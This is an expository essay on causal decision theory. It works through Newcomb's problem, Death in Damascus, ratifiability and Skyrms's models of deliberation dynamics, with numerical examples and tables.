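# Foreseeable regret and the dynamics of deliberation in causal decision theory

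## How causal decision theory scores an act (1969–1981)

According to causal decision theory, a rational agent works out how much good she can expect each available act to bring about and picks one that ranks highest. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s in response to a puzzle about a predictor. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory, the agent ranks acts by how welcome the news would be that she had performed them. The two rankings usually agree, because an act that causes good outcomes is normally also a sign of them.

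Causal decision theory ranks acts using the agent's beliefs, which may include beliefs about what she will choose. In some decisions, settling on an act gives her evidence about her circumstances, and given that evidence a different act scores higher. She then regrets her choice before she has carried it out, and she could have foreseen that regret. Since the late 1970s philosophers have disagreed about whether such regret shows that she chose irrationally, that the theory is mistaken, or nothing much about either. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly how the theory scores acts.

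### Credence, utility and updating

Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Decision theorists describe her using credences and utilities. Her credences are her degrees of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and her utilities measure how much she wants each possible outcome. Passing is worth 10 to her and failing 0, and the effort of studying subtracts 2 whether she passes or fails.

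Suppose also that she thinks she is as likely to study as not. She gives credence 0.45 to studying and passing, 0.05 to studying and failing, 0.2 to passing without studying and 0.3 to failing without studying. Her credence that she will pass is then 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65. Her conditional credence that she will pass, given that she studies, is her credence in both divided by her credence in studying, or 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Given that she does not study, it is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If she becomes certain that she will study, and learns nothing else, her credence that she will pass should rise from 0.65 to 0.9, her earlier conditional credence. Philosophers call this updating by conditionalisation.

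An expected utility is an average of utilities, weighted by credences. If the weights are the conditional credences, studying scores 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7 and not studying scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so she should study.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the student to illustrate a bad argument for not studying. If she is going to pass, studying is wasted effort (8 against 10), and if she is going to fail, it is also wasted effort (−2 against 0), so she does better not to study either way. The argument appeals to dominance. One act dominates another if it is better in every possible state of the world. The argument fails here because studying raises the chance of a pass, so she cannot treat "I pass" and "I fail" as fixed while she compares the acts. Dominance reasoning needs states that are independent of the acts, but "independent" can mean two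 things, and in 1969 a puzzle appeared in which the states are independent of the acts in one sense but not the other.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Nozick (1969) published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A being has already predicted her choice, and as far as she knows, it has never been wrong about her choices. It put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone.

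*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) uses smaller sums to make the arithmetic easier to follow. Mary can take either box A alone or both box A and box B. Box B contains $1 for sure. The predictor has put $10 in box A if he predicted that she would take A alone, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Mary thinks he is 90% reliable whichever option she chooses, and she values every dollar equally.

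The evidential expected utility of an act A weights each outcome O by its credence conditional on the act:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) × U(O), summed over outcomes O.

For Mary this gives

- box A alone: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- both boxes: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2

So by the evidential rule, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Mary should leave the dollar where it is. But the predictor has already acted, so the $10 is either in the box or not.

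| | Box A is empty | Box A holds $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take A alone | 0 | 10 |
| Take both | 1 | 11 |

In each column, taking both boxes is better by exactly 1. The argument for taking both has the same form as the student's argument, but a causal decision theorist distinguishes the two cases. Studying helps cause a pass, whereas Mary's choice is evidence about what is in the box but can't change it.

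David Lewis thought that the evidential rule amounted to managing the news. Lewis (1981), in *Causal decision theory*, describes an agent who can take a small good, worth g, and who may also suffer a great evil, worth −e, over which she has no influence at all. By the evidential rule she should refuse the good whenever taking it is bad enough news, that is, whenever

Cr(evil | take the good) − Cr(evil | refuse it) > g / e.

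Refusing only spares her the bad news and does nothing to prevent the evil, and Lewis compared someone who refuses on these grounds to an ostrich. In Mary's case the good is the dollar and the evil is missing out on the $10, so the threshold is 1/10, and the difference in her credences is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Even a predictor who is right just over 55% of the time would push the difference above 1/10 and put A alone first in the evidential ranking.

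The puzzle doesn't depend on science fiction. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, describes a case in which a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence that one has the gene, but abstaining doesn't change one's genes. Similarly, suppose two prisoners who know that they think alike must each decide whether to cooperate, and they cannot communicate. For each of them, cooperating is evidence that the other will cooperate too, but it has no effect on what the other does.

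Some philosophers reject the causal verdict because people who take only the opaque box tend to end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the debate as ongoing, with several contemporary philosophers leaning towards the evidential side. But foreseeable regret is a difficulty even for people who accept that Mary should take both boxes.

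### Averaging over causal states

Lewis's way of scoring an act has two steps. The agent first lists the causal states she might be in. A causal state, K, is a hypothesis about how outcomes depend causally on her acts (Lewis's term is "dependency hypothesis", and Arntzenius's is "causal situation"). Within each causal state she works out what the act is worth:

EU_K(A) = Σ Cr(O | A and K) × U(O), summed over outcomes O.

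Then she averages these values, weighting each state by her credence in it:

CU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × EU_K(A), summed over causal states K.

An act's causal expected utility is the sum of its values in each state K, weighted by Cr(K), the agent's plain credence that she is in K. An evidential decision theorist would instead use Cr(K | A), her credence in K given the act. Mary has two causal states, "A is empty" and "A holds $10". If p is her credence that A holds $10, taking A alone scores 10p, and taking both scores 11p + 1 × (1 − p) = 10p + 1. Taking both therefore scores 1 more for any value of p, however accurate she thinks the predictor is.

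In Newcomb's problem the causal states are easy to identify, because the contents of the box and Mary's act together settle what she gets. In general, a causal state has to specify what would happen under every act. Lewis gives the example of a cat called Bruce, whom he can brush, stroke or leave alone, and who may purr loudly, softly or not at all. In one causal state, Bruce would purr loudly if brushed, softly if stroked, and not at all if left alone. In another, he wouldn't purr whatever Lewis did. Three possible responses to each of three acts give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 causal states, and Lewis's credence is spread over them. He has no influence over which state is actual, though in some of them he has a great deal of influence over the purring.

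If the world is indeterministic, no state of this kind may settle the outcome. Arntzenius then asks only that the state and the act together fix the chance of each outcome. The reason for wanting states this detailed is that nothing the agent could learn before acting will then change what an act is worth within a state. News can only move her credence from one state to another. (Arntzenius gets to this requirement from a principle that present desires should match expected later ones.)

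Several philosophers arrived at theories of this kind in the same decade by different routes. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the conditional credence in an outcome given an act with the credence in a conditional, "if I were to do A, then O would happen". The best-known development of this idea is Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which had circulated as a discussion paper since January 1976. Their version works if there is always a fact about what would happen. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows how it can go wrong otherwise. Suppose someone offers you, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, you should give credence 0 to both "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100", so the bet has an expected utility of 0,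 as though it were harmless. Lewis avoided this problem by using conditionals about chances. In 1980, Brian Skyrms preferred to avoid unanalysed conditionals altogether, and took each state to be a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence that matter to the outcome.

A later version, by Joyce (1999), uses imaging, which differs from conditionalisation in how it reassigns credence. Suppose Mary thinks she is equally likely to take A alone or to take both. Then she gives 0.45 to taking A alone and finding $10, 0.05 to taking A alone and finding nothing, 0.45 to taking both with A empty, and 0.05 to taking both with $10 in A. To conditionalise on taking A alone, she rules out the possibilities in which she takes both and scales up the rest, so her credence in the $10 rises to 0.9. To image on taking A alone, she moves the credence of each possibility in which she takes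 both to the nearest possibility in which she takes A alone, which is the one where A has the same contents. Her credence in the $10 is then 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, the same as before imaging.

Lewis suggested that the versions of causal decision theory of his day "have more in common than meets the eye". Armendt, who gave the theory an axiomatic foundation, thought the differences philosophically significant. Gallow proves that the main formulas give the same scores under fairly natural assumptions about chance and evidence. For Mary, taking both boxes scores higher by 1 on all of them.

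### Why the choice of states matters

Before Lewis, the statistician Leonard Savage had defined expected utility with unconditional credences in states. Lewis's formula adds only the instruction to use causal states. Arntzenius uses a baseball bet to show that Savage's formula is unusable without some restriction on what counts as a state.

Harry has credence 0.9 that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox. He must take one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins him $1 if they win and loses him $2 if they don't. A bet on the Red Sox wins him $2 if they win and loses him $1 if they don't. With "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win" as his states, he gets

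- bet on the Yankees: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7
- bet on the Red Sox: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.7

and he backs the Yankees, as he obviously should. Now let him use the states "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet".

| | I win my bet | I lose my bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | 2 | −1 |

The bet on the Red Sox is better by 1 in each column, so it gets the higher score whatever credences Harry has in winning and losing. If he bets this way game after game, and the Yankees do win 90% of the time, he loses an average of 70 cents a game when he could have made 70 cents by betting on the Yankees. An evidential decision theorist avoids this problem by using Harry's credence in winning conditional on each bet, which is 0.9 for the Yankees and 0.1 for the Red Sox. The scores are then 0.7 for the Yankees bet and −0.7 for the Red Sox bet, as before, and they would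 be the same however he divided up the possibilities.

The table for Harry's bad reasoning has the same structure as Mary's, including the margin of 1, so a causal decision theorist needs a reason to trust dominance in one case and not the other.

Arntzenius diagnoses the problem as a correlation between the acts and the states "I win" and "I lose". In a large population of bettors, half might always back the Yankees and half the Red Sox. If the Yankees win 90% of the time whichever team a bettor backs, how people bet is not correlated with which team wins. But 90% of bets on the Yankees win and only 10% of bets on the Red Sox do, so winning a bet is correlated with the team backed. When the agent's credences match the actual frequencies, the act with the highest causal expected utility is guaranteed to have the highest average payoff if acts and states are uncorrelated, but not if they are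 correlated.

Arntzenius sees that this demand can't hold in every case. In Newcomb's problem, 90% of the people who take A alone find $10 in it, against 10% of those who take both. The correlation is as strong as in Harry's case, but Arntzenius maintains that the contents of the box are the right states to use. So he limits the demand to normal circumstances, where an agent can respect his principle about desires and still act just as an evidential decision theorist would. In those circumstances, which exclude Newcomb's problem, she should choose states that she expects to be uncorrelated with her acts.

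This rule for picking states is a bit unsatisfying, since one has to know already that Newcomb's problem is an exception. Joyce reports two conditions, due to Gibbard, that identify suitable states more directly. Savage's formula measures the causal value of an act if the agent is certain how good or bad the outcome of each act would be in each state, and certain that the states are counterfactually independent of what she does. The states "I win" and "I lose" meet the condition about outcomes but fail the one about independence, because if the Yankees are going to win, Harry would win by backing them and lose by backing the Red Sox. The contents of Mary's box meet both conditions, and in particular they would be the same whichever way she chose, however well her choice predicts them.

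### Credences that move when the agent decides

A causal state can be causally independent of an act and still be correlated with it. Causal decision theorists allow this because it gives the answer they want in Newcomb's problem. The correlation also means that the weights in their formula can change while the agent is making up her mind.

Mary's credence that box A holds $10 is an average of her two conditional credences, weighted by her credences in her own acts. If x is her credence that she will take A alone, then

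Cr($10 in A) = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x.

As x changes, so do both scores.

| Credence that she will take A alone | Credence that A holds $10 | Score of A alone | Score of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |

The evidential expected utilities, 9 and 2, appear in different rows of this table. Each is an act's causal score once Mary is sure she will perform it. An evidential decision theorist compares these scores across rows, while a causal decision theorist compares the two acts within the row that matches Mary's current beliefs. In every row, taking both boxes scores 1 higher. If she decides to take both, she becomes more pessimistic about what is in box A, but she has no reason to wish she had decided otherwise.

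That stability comes from dominance. Take any decision with two acts, A and B, and two causal states. Let d₁ be the amount by which A beats B in state 1, let d₂ be the amount by which it beats B in state 2, and let p be the agent's credence in state 1. Then

CU(A) − CU(B) = p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₂.

If d₁ and d₂ are both positive, A dominates, and no change in p can alter the ranking. If one is positive and the other negative, the ranking reverses at p = d₂ / (d₂ − d₁). Since p always lies between Cr(state 1 | A) and Cr(state 1 | B), a change in how likely the agent thinks she is to choose A can reverse the ranking whenever this threshold lies strictly between those two values.

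The direction of the correlation matters too. Suppose A is the better act in state 1. If choosing A is evidence for state 1, A looks better the more the agent inclines towards it, and the same goes for B. If choosing A is evidence against state 1, each act looks worse the more she inclines towards it. When that correlation is strong enough to carry p past the flipping point in both directions, she will rank whichever act she settles on below the other. The standard example is Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, where a man's choice of city is evidence that Death has an appointment with him there.

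## Choices that undermine themselves and the test of ratifiability (1978–1988)

In Gibbard and Harper's version of the story, a man in Damascus runs into Death, who looks surprised and then says he will come for him tomorrow. That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo. Death knocks on his door there the next day and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, mentions earlier versions, including a 1933 play by Somerset Maugham and others going back to the ninth century or earlier.

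Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by adding that Death works from an appointment book, which lists a time and a city for each person. Someone dies if and only if the book is right about where he will be. The entries are made weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man knows all this. Going to Aleppo would be strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo for him, but it wouldn't affect the entry.

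Khan gives a version in which survival is worth 10 and the journey costs 1.

| | The book says Damascus | The book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| The man stays | 0 | 10 |
| The man flees | 9 | −1 |

Let Death be 99% reliable whichever city the man chooses. Once the man has decided to stay, his credence that Death will be in Damascus is 0.99, and the causal expected utilities are

- staying: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1
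- fleeing: 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × (−1) = 8.9

So he should flee. But once he has decided to flee, his credence that Death will be in Damascus is only 0.01, and he gets

- staying: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- fleeing: 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.9

So he should stay. The ranking of his options flips when his credence that Death will be in Damascus is 11/20 = 0.55, and either decision moves his credence well past that point. Leaning towards any act makes another look better, which philosophers call decision instability.

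An evidential decision theorist avoids this trouble because she compares 0.1 for staying with −0.9 for fleeing, and so she stays. According to Khan, Gibbard and Harper thought the causal theory was right to leave the man unsettled, since making either choice would give him reason to prefer the other. They did not yet have the term "ratifiable" for a choice that still looks best once it is made.

### Jeffrey's test

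Richard Jeffrey introduced the term "ratifiability" in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, for a different purpose. He had come to think his evidential theory gave the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem, and he wanted to correct the theory without using causal notions. He proposed choosing for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen".

If Mary had decided to take box A alone, she would want to change her mind, since taking both boxes always scores 1 higher. If she had decided to take both, she would stick with her decision. Jeffrey called the second kind of decision ratifiable.

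Jeffrey's own definition was informal. The formula that later writers use comes from William Harper, Gibbard's co-author. Write CU_A(B) for the causal expected utility of act B according to someone who has decided on act A:

CU_A(B) = Σ Cr(K | A) × EU_K(B), summed over causal states K.

Then A is ratifiable if and only if CU_A(A) ≥ CU_A(B) for every available act B.

In this formula, supposing that the agent has decided to do A changes the agent's credence in each causal state. The formula then evaluates B by its value in each state, without changing those credences further. When B is A, the formula gives A's evidential expected utility, as it did in Mary's case.

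Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, argues that this is the only formal definition that makes sense, and that it defeats Jeffrey's purpose. To apply it, an agent must already know which states she cannot influence. That is a causal judgement, and once she has made it she can calculate causal expected utilities directly. Jeffrey reported another difficulty, raised by Bas van Fraassen, with a prisoner's dilemma played against one's own clone. If a prisoner might fail to carry out his decision, what he does can still be evidence about what the clone does, even after he has decided, so the misleading correlation that Jeffrey wanted to remove may remain.

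In 1987 the economist Robert Aumann relied on ratifiability, without calling it that, in a proof about how rational players behave in games. Skyrms extracts a lemma from the proof. Suppose an agent will learn something before she acts, is sure that she will then maximise expected utility, and knows which act she would choose for each thing she might learn. She must then be certain that she will choose an act that is ratifiable by her present credences. This is because if an act A is best given each piece of news that would lead her to choose it, A is also best given only that one of those pieces arrives. For her, learning that one of them arrives amounts to learning that she chooses A.

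An agent facing Newcomb's problem who knows this much about herself is already certain that she will take both boxes, but no agent can know this much in Death in Damascus, because neither city is ratifiable.

### Ratifiability as a requirement

Howard Sobel in 1983, and Harper and Paul Weirich over the next few years, brought ratifiability into causal decision theory to restrict or supplement the instruction to maximise causal expected utility. Harper's rule, in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986), is to set aside every unratifiable act and then choose, from the rest, an act with the highest causal expected utility by current credences. Harper admits that this is radical, since it can exclude the act that currently scores highest. In its defence, he argues that committing to an unratifiable act gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational.

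Skyrms's shell game shows how much the rule can exclude. An agent picks one of three shells and keeps the money under it. A predictor has already placed the money according to his prediction of her choice, and she is certain that his prediction is right.

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick shell 1 | $0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick shell 2 | 0 | $10 | $200 |
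| Pick shell 3 | 0 | $100 | $20 |

Someone who decides on shell 2 will wish she had picked shell 3, and vice versa. Only shell 1 is ratifiable, and it pays a dime. If the chooser starts out thinking each prediction equally likely, the expected payoff is about 3 cents for shell 1, $70 for shell 2 and $40 for shell 3. Harper calculates that shell 1 has the highest expected payoff only if she is more than 99.86% sure that the predictor expected her to pick it. Andy Egan later used his own three-option case to argue against requiring ratifiability.

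### Leaving the choice to a coin

Harper answers both problems by adding mixed acts to the agent's options. A mixed act leads to each of several acts with a fixed probability, as when the man tosses a coin to choose where he spends tomorrow. Game theorists had long used such acts to solve many games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no definite move is safe against an opponent who foresees it, so the solution is to randomise. Harper thinks unstable decisions are no stranger than these games.

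He assumes that Death can foresee which mixed act the man will choose, but not how the coin will land. If the man stays with probability s, and his credence about Death's whereabouts is the corresponding average of his credences given each pure act, then his credence that Death will be in Damascus is 0.99s + 0.01(1 − s) = 0.01 + 0.98s. When s is about 0.551, this equals 0.55, and staying, fleeing and every mixture of them score 4.5. The mixed act with that value of s is therefore ratifiable, because no option scores higher given that he has chosen it. (Khan gives the probability of fleeing as 0.474, but with 99% reliability it comes to about 0.449.) The man's chance of survival rises from 1% to about a half. In the shell game, picking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and is worth about $73.

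Harper uses the same idea to answer an objection from Reed Richter, who imagined two partners expecting to choose alike. They get 10 each if both choose A, 100 each if they choose differently, and −1000 each if both choose B. Richter thought a sensible person would choose A to avoid the −1000 outcome, but A is unratifiable because anyone who expects her partner to choose A does better with B. Harper replies that each partner should choose A with probability 0.9244. If both do so, each has an expected utility of 16.8, compared with 10 if both choose A.

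These results depend on what the agent can infer about the predictor from choosing a mixed act. Harper also considers a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death has a utility of −100, and staying adds 5 because the man can visit his mother. He recommends an even chance of staying or leaving, which guarantees an expected utility of −47.5 wherever Death goes. But if Death is a perfect predictor and the man's credence about Death's whereabouts matches his mixture, then given the even mixture, staying has an expected utility of −45 and leaving −50, so he would rather stay for certain. Under these assumptions, the ratifiable mixture has him staying with probability 0.525. The even mixture is ratifiable only if choosing it gives him a credence of 0.525 that Death will be in Damascus.

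Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, gives conditions under which the proposal works. With finitely many acts and states, a ratifiable mixed act always exists if two things are true. First, randomising must not itself affect the outcome, so that the outcome of a mixed act in any state is the corresponding mixture of the pure outcomes. Second, the agent's credences given a mixed act must be the corresponding average of her credences given the pure acts. The proof resembles John Nash's proof that finite games have equilibria. It maps each act to the best acts for someone who has decided on it, then uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some act is itself among the best acts for someone who has decided on it.

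Without these conditions there may be no ratifiable act. A mixed act never scores higher than the best of the pure acts it combines, so in the Damascus case tossing the coin only ties with staying and fleeing. If using the coin is even slightly worse for the man, the mixed act is no longer ratifiable. Halpern also describes a predictor who hides $1,000 in a red or a blue box. He uses the red box if he expects the agent to randomise, and otherwise the box he expects her not to choose. Randomising is then evidence that the money is in the red box, choosing red is evidence that it is in the blue box, and choosing blue is evidence that it is in the red box. In Weirich's 1985 version of the Damascus case, Death finds out that the man has used a coin and hunts him down wherever he is.

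Harper called cases with no ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and was content for the theory to recommend nothing in them. Halpern doesn't find a penalty for randomising pathological, since randomising takes mental effort. Armendt's related complaint is that adding options to a hard decision problem and solving the new one may leave the original unsolved. This seems right to me about Damascus too, since a man without a coin to toss still has to choose where to be tomorrow.

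### Weirich's two stages

In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) sought a rule for cases where randomising is impossible or heavily penalised. Weirich holds that some unratifiable choices are plainly rational even then, such as staying in Damascus when travel has a cost, or choosing shell 3 in the shell game. In Weirich's view, the fact that fleeing looks better to someone who has decided to stay is not a decisive objection to staying, because fleeing is unratifiable too.

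Weirich also objects to how Harper chooses between ratifiable acts. Suppose a kindly demon pays 1 for act A if he predicted A, 2 for act B if he predicted B, and nothing otherwise. Both acts are ratifiable. Harper's rule compares them using the credences the agent has before she decides, which are out of date as soon as she does. An agent who happens to be confident that the demon predicted A will therefore choose A, even though deciding on B would have made her certain of getting 2.

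Weirich's own rule has two stages. The first replaces ratifiability with a weaker condition, under which the agent discards every opposed act. An act is opposed if, given a decision on it, some rival scores higher and no path leads from that rival back to it. A path leads from one act to another if the agent can get there in a series of steps, where each step is to an act that scores at least as well as the current act, given a decision on the current act.

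Taking box A alone is opposed because, given that decision, taking both boxes scores higher, and someone who has decided to take both has no reason to switch back. Staying in Damascus is unopposed because someone who decides to flee instead then has reason to switch back to staying. Choosing any of the three shells is also unopposed.

In the second stage, the agent ranks the remaining acts by a "backtracking" expected utility. When she supposes that she performs an act, she also supposes the earlier facts that would go with it, such as her disposition to choose it and the resulting prediction. If the predictor is certain to be right, staying in Damascus is worth 0 and fleeing is worth −1, so the man stays. The shells are worth $0.10, $10 and $20, so the agent picks shell 3.

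This rule always gives an answer when there are finitely many acts. An agent can start with any act and, whenever her current act is opposed, move to a rival that opposes it. She can never return to an act she has left, so she must eventually reach one that is unopposed. The second stage then has at least one act to rank. Weirich (1988) presents the rule as maximising backtracking utility among "causally ratifiable" options and proves that it yields a solution in every finite decision problem. Harper's notion of ratifiability could not support that proof, since neither city passes his test.

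The second stage is a step "outside the confines of pure causal decision theory", as Weirich puts it. It uses the kind of reasoning that causal decision theorists reject in Newcomb's problem, though only among acts that have survived a causal test. It also requires an account of which earlier facts should vary with the act, and Weirich concedes that he has no full theory of this.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* gives an example in which neither choice is ratifiable. A nearly perfect predictor has filled a black box and a white box. If he expected the agent to open the black box, it holds $2 and the white one holds $1,000,000. If he expected her to open the white box, it holds $1 and the black one holds $1,000. An evidential decision theorist opens the black box, because $2 is better than $1. Yet as she reaches for it, she is almost certain that the white box holds $1,000,000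 and that her choice makes no difference to what is in it. Schwarz thinks opening the black box is just as irrational as leaving the extra money behind in Newcomb's problem.

He is arguing against evidential decision theory, but Weirich's rule also picks the black box. Weirich could answer that switching to white would only give her a reason to switch back. Schwarz agrees that deciding on white would also be irrational, and concludes that she should stay undecided.

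### A reason against an act, or a ban on it

The calculations for Damascus show that a man who decides to stay will then have reason to prefer fleeing. He can foresee this, and it is natural to count it against staying. Harper's requirement goes further and forbids staying as irrational. One can accept that unratifiability is a reason against an act without accepting that it forbids the act, because such a reason can be outweighed or can apply equally to every other option. If the man has no coin to toss, Harper's requirement forbids both staying and fleeing.

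Suppose an act stays ratifiable up to the moment of choice, and the agent's credences in the states given each act change smoothly as she deliberates. Skyrms proves that if she ends up certain that she will perform that act, it has maximal causal expected utility at that moment. This result favours ratifiable acts, because an agent who pursues one in this way won't find at the end that another would have been better.

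Shell 1 has this guarantee and still pays only a dime. A causal decision theorist can't dismiss the low payoff just by citing Newcomb's problem, where the ratifiable choice also tends to go with less money. Taking both boxes there has a higher causal expected utility than taking one, whatever the agent currently believes, whereas shell 1 has a lower causal expected utility than some other shell at almost any credences she might start with. Harper's ban therefore conflicts with maximising causal expected utility, and unless she can randomise, she gives up a certain $20 for a choice she won't regret. Intuitions about such cases differ, though. Weirich notes that Ellery Eells judged a similar case the other way.

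Włodek Rabinowicz argued in 1988 that an agent should choose by her current causal expected utilities instead of requiring her choice to be ratifiable. Skyrms allows that an agent who sees she has no ratifiable option may as well do this, whatever regrets she anticipates. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) rejects the ratifiability requirement outright, but adds that before choosing, an agent should take into account everything she can learn about what her acts would cause from her own deliberation.

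## Deliberation as step-by-step revision of credences (1982–1990)

A man in Damascus who has no coin to toss can still go on thinking. In a 1982 paper called "Causal Decision Theory", Brian Skyrms modelled where that kind of thinking leads. The paper includes a case about a mean demon, which, as Armendt points out, has the same form as Death in Damascus. (The same paper has a nice demon, who reappears as the kindly demon in Weirich.)

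Ratifiability tests how an act looks to someone who has already decided on it. Skyrms modelled the period before the decision, when the agent's credence in each act is between 0 and 1. *Equilibria and the dynamics of rational deliberation* (Skyrms 1992) outlines the model, in which the agent calculates expected utilities, moves towards the act that scores highest, revises her beliefs about her circumstances in light of this, and calculates again. *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (Skyrms 1990) develops the model at book length and applies it to games.

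### The status quo and seeking the good

In the model, as Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, sets it out, an agent's state of indecision is a set of credences in her acts, adding up to 1. The status quo is the average of the acts' causal expected utilities, weighted by those credences:

SQ = Σ P(A) × CU(A), summed over acts A.

Suppose the man in Damascus has credence 0.2 that he will flee. His credence that Damascus is written in the book is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794. Fleeing scores 6.94, staying scores 2.06, and the status quo scores 0.2 × 6.94 + 0.8 × 2.06 = 3.036. The status quo score is how well he could expect to fare if he were forced to choose now and his credences were good estimates of what he would do.

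Fleeing beats the status quo, so he should become more confident that he will flee. Skyrms required any rule for revising act credences to "seek the good", which means that

- the rule raises the agent's credence in an act only if that act scores higher than the status quo
- if any acts score higher than the status quo, the rule raises her total credence in those acts.

Many rules meet these conditions, because they don't fix how far her credences should move in each round.

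Even though fleeing scores highest, the man doesn't simply flee. Skyrms's reason, as Pacuit (2012) explains in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, is that it would be incoherent for an agent to stop deliberating while she thinks that further deliberation might change her decision. Skyrms supported this with versions of a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, according to which an agent who can learn something for free before choosing should expect to do at least as well by learning it. The man learns from his own calculation. When he finds that fleeing scores higher, he learns something about what he is likely to do, and therefore about where Death is likely to be. Huttegger describes such a deliberator as treating an act's current score as her best estimate of its final score. That would explain why she leans towards the act without committing herself to it.

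### The Nash rule in Damascus

Skyrms's book works mostly with two rules. One comes from John Nash's equilibrium proof. Let cov(A), the "covetability" of act A, be the amount by which A beats the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't beat it. The agent's new credence in A is

P'(A) = (k × P(A) + cov(A)) / (k + sum of cov),

where the sum runs over all her acts and k is a positive number. Adding the covetabilities favours the better acts, and the division makes the credences add up to 1 again.

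The rule takes a simple form for Mary in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes always scores 1 more than taking box A alone, so if x is her credence that she will take A alone, taking both beats the status quo by x. Her new credence that she will take A alone is therefore kx / (k + x). With k = 1 and a starting credence of 1/2, this credence goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. She approaches certainty that she will take both boxes but never reaches it. In practice one has to decide how close to certainty is close enough, and Pacuit mentions that implementations of the model use a "satisficing level".

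In Damascus the ranking of the acts can change along the way. Let x now be the man's credence that he will flee. He updates his credences about Death's whereabouts by Jeffrey conditioning, which means that he changes his act credences and keeps his credences conditional on each act fixed. So he continues to think that Death is 99% reliable whichever city he chooses, and his credence that the book says Damascus is 0.99 − 0.98x. The scores are

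- staying: 0.1 + 9.8x
- fleeing: 8.9 − 9.8x

They are equal when x = 22/49, or about 0.449. Below that value fleeing scores higher, and above it staying does.

Starting from x = 0.2, fleeing has a covetability of 6.94 − 3.036 = 3.904 and staying has a covetability of 0. With k = 50, his new credence in fleeing is (50 × 0.2 + 3.904) / (50 + 3.904) = 0.258. He then recalculates the scores using this credence. The table shows his credence in fleeing over five rounds for three values of k.

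| Round | k = 50 | k = 3 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.258 | 0.652 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.349 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.543 | 0.870 |
| 4 | 0.347 | 0.407 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.490 | 0.872 |

With k = 50, his credence rises slowly towards 0.449. With k = 3, it repeatedly overshoots that value, but by less each time. With k = 1, it ends up alternating forever between about 0.87 and about 0.11. In every round he becomes fairly sure that he will do one thing, then finds that the other would be much better.

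Skyrms called k the index of caution. The higher it is, the more slowly the agent moves towards acts that currently look better. How cautious a given k is depends on the scale of the utilities, since doubling every utility has the same effect as halving k. So k = 50 is cautious when the utilities range from −1 to 10, but would be reckless if they ran into the thousands.

### Why overshooting matters

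As the man leans towards fleeing, the advantage of fleeing shrinks. After a small step the scores have changed little and are still a fair guide, but a large step can take him past the point where the ranking reverses.

Whether a step is too large depends on what happens to small errors near the equilibrium. Suppose his credence in fleeing is slightly below 0.449. One round with the Nash rule multiplies the gap by about 1 − 5.95/k, and a negative factor means he has crossed to the other side. If he starts slightly above 0.449, the factor is about 1 − 3.95/k. When k is above 5.95, both factors lie between 0 and 1, so he approaches the equilibrium without crossing it. When k is below 3.95, both are negative, and he crosses it every round. The error still shrinks over two rounds if the product of the factors is less than 1, which requires k to be above about 2.37. With k = 3 the product is about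 0.31. With k = 2 it is about 1.93, so he drifts away from the equilibrium even if he starts very close to it.

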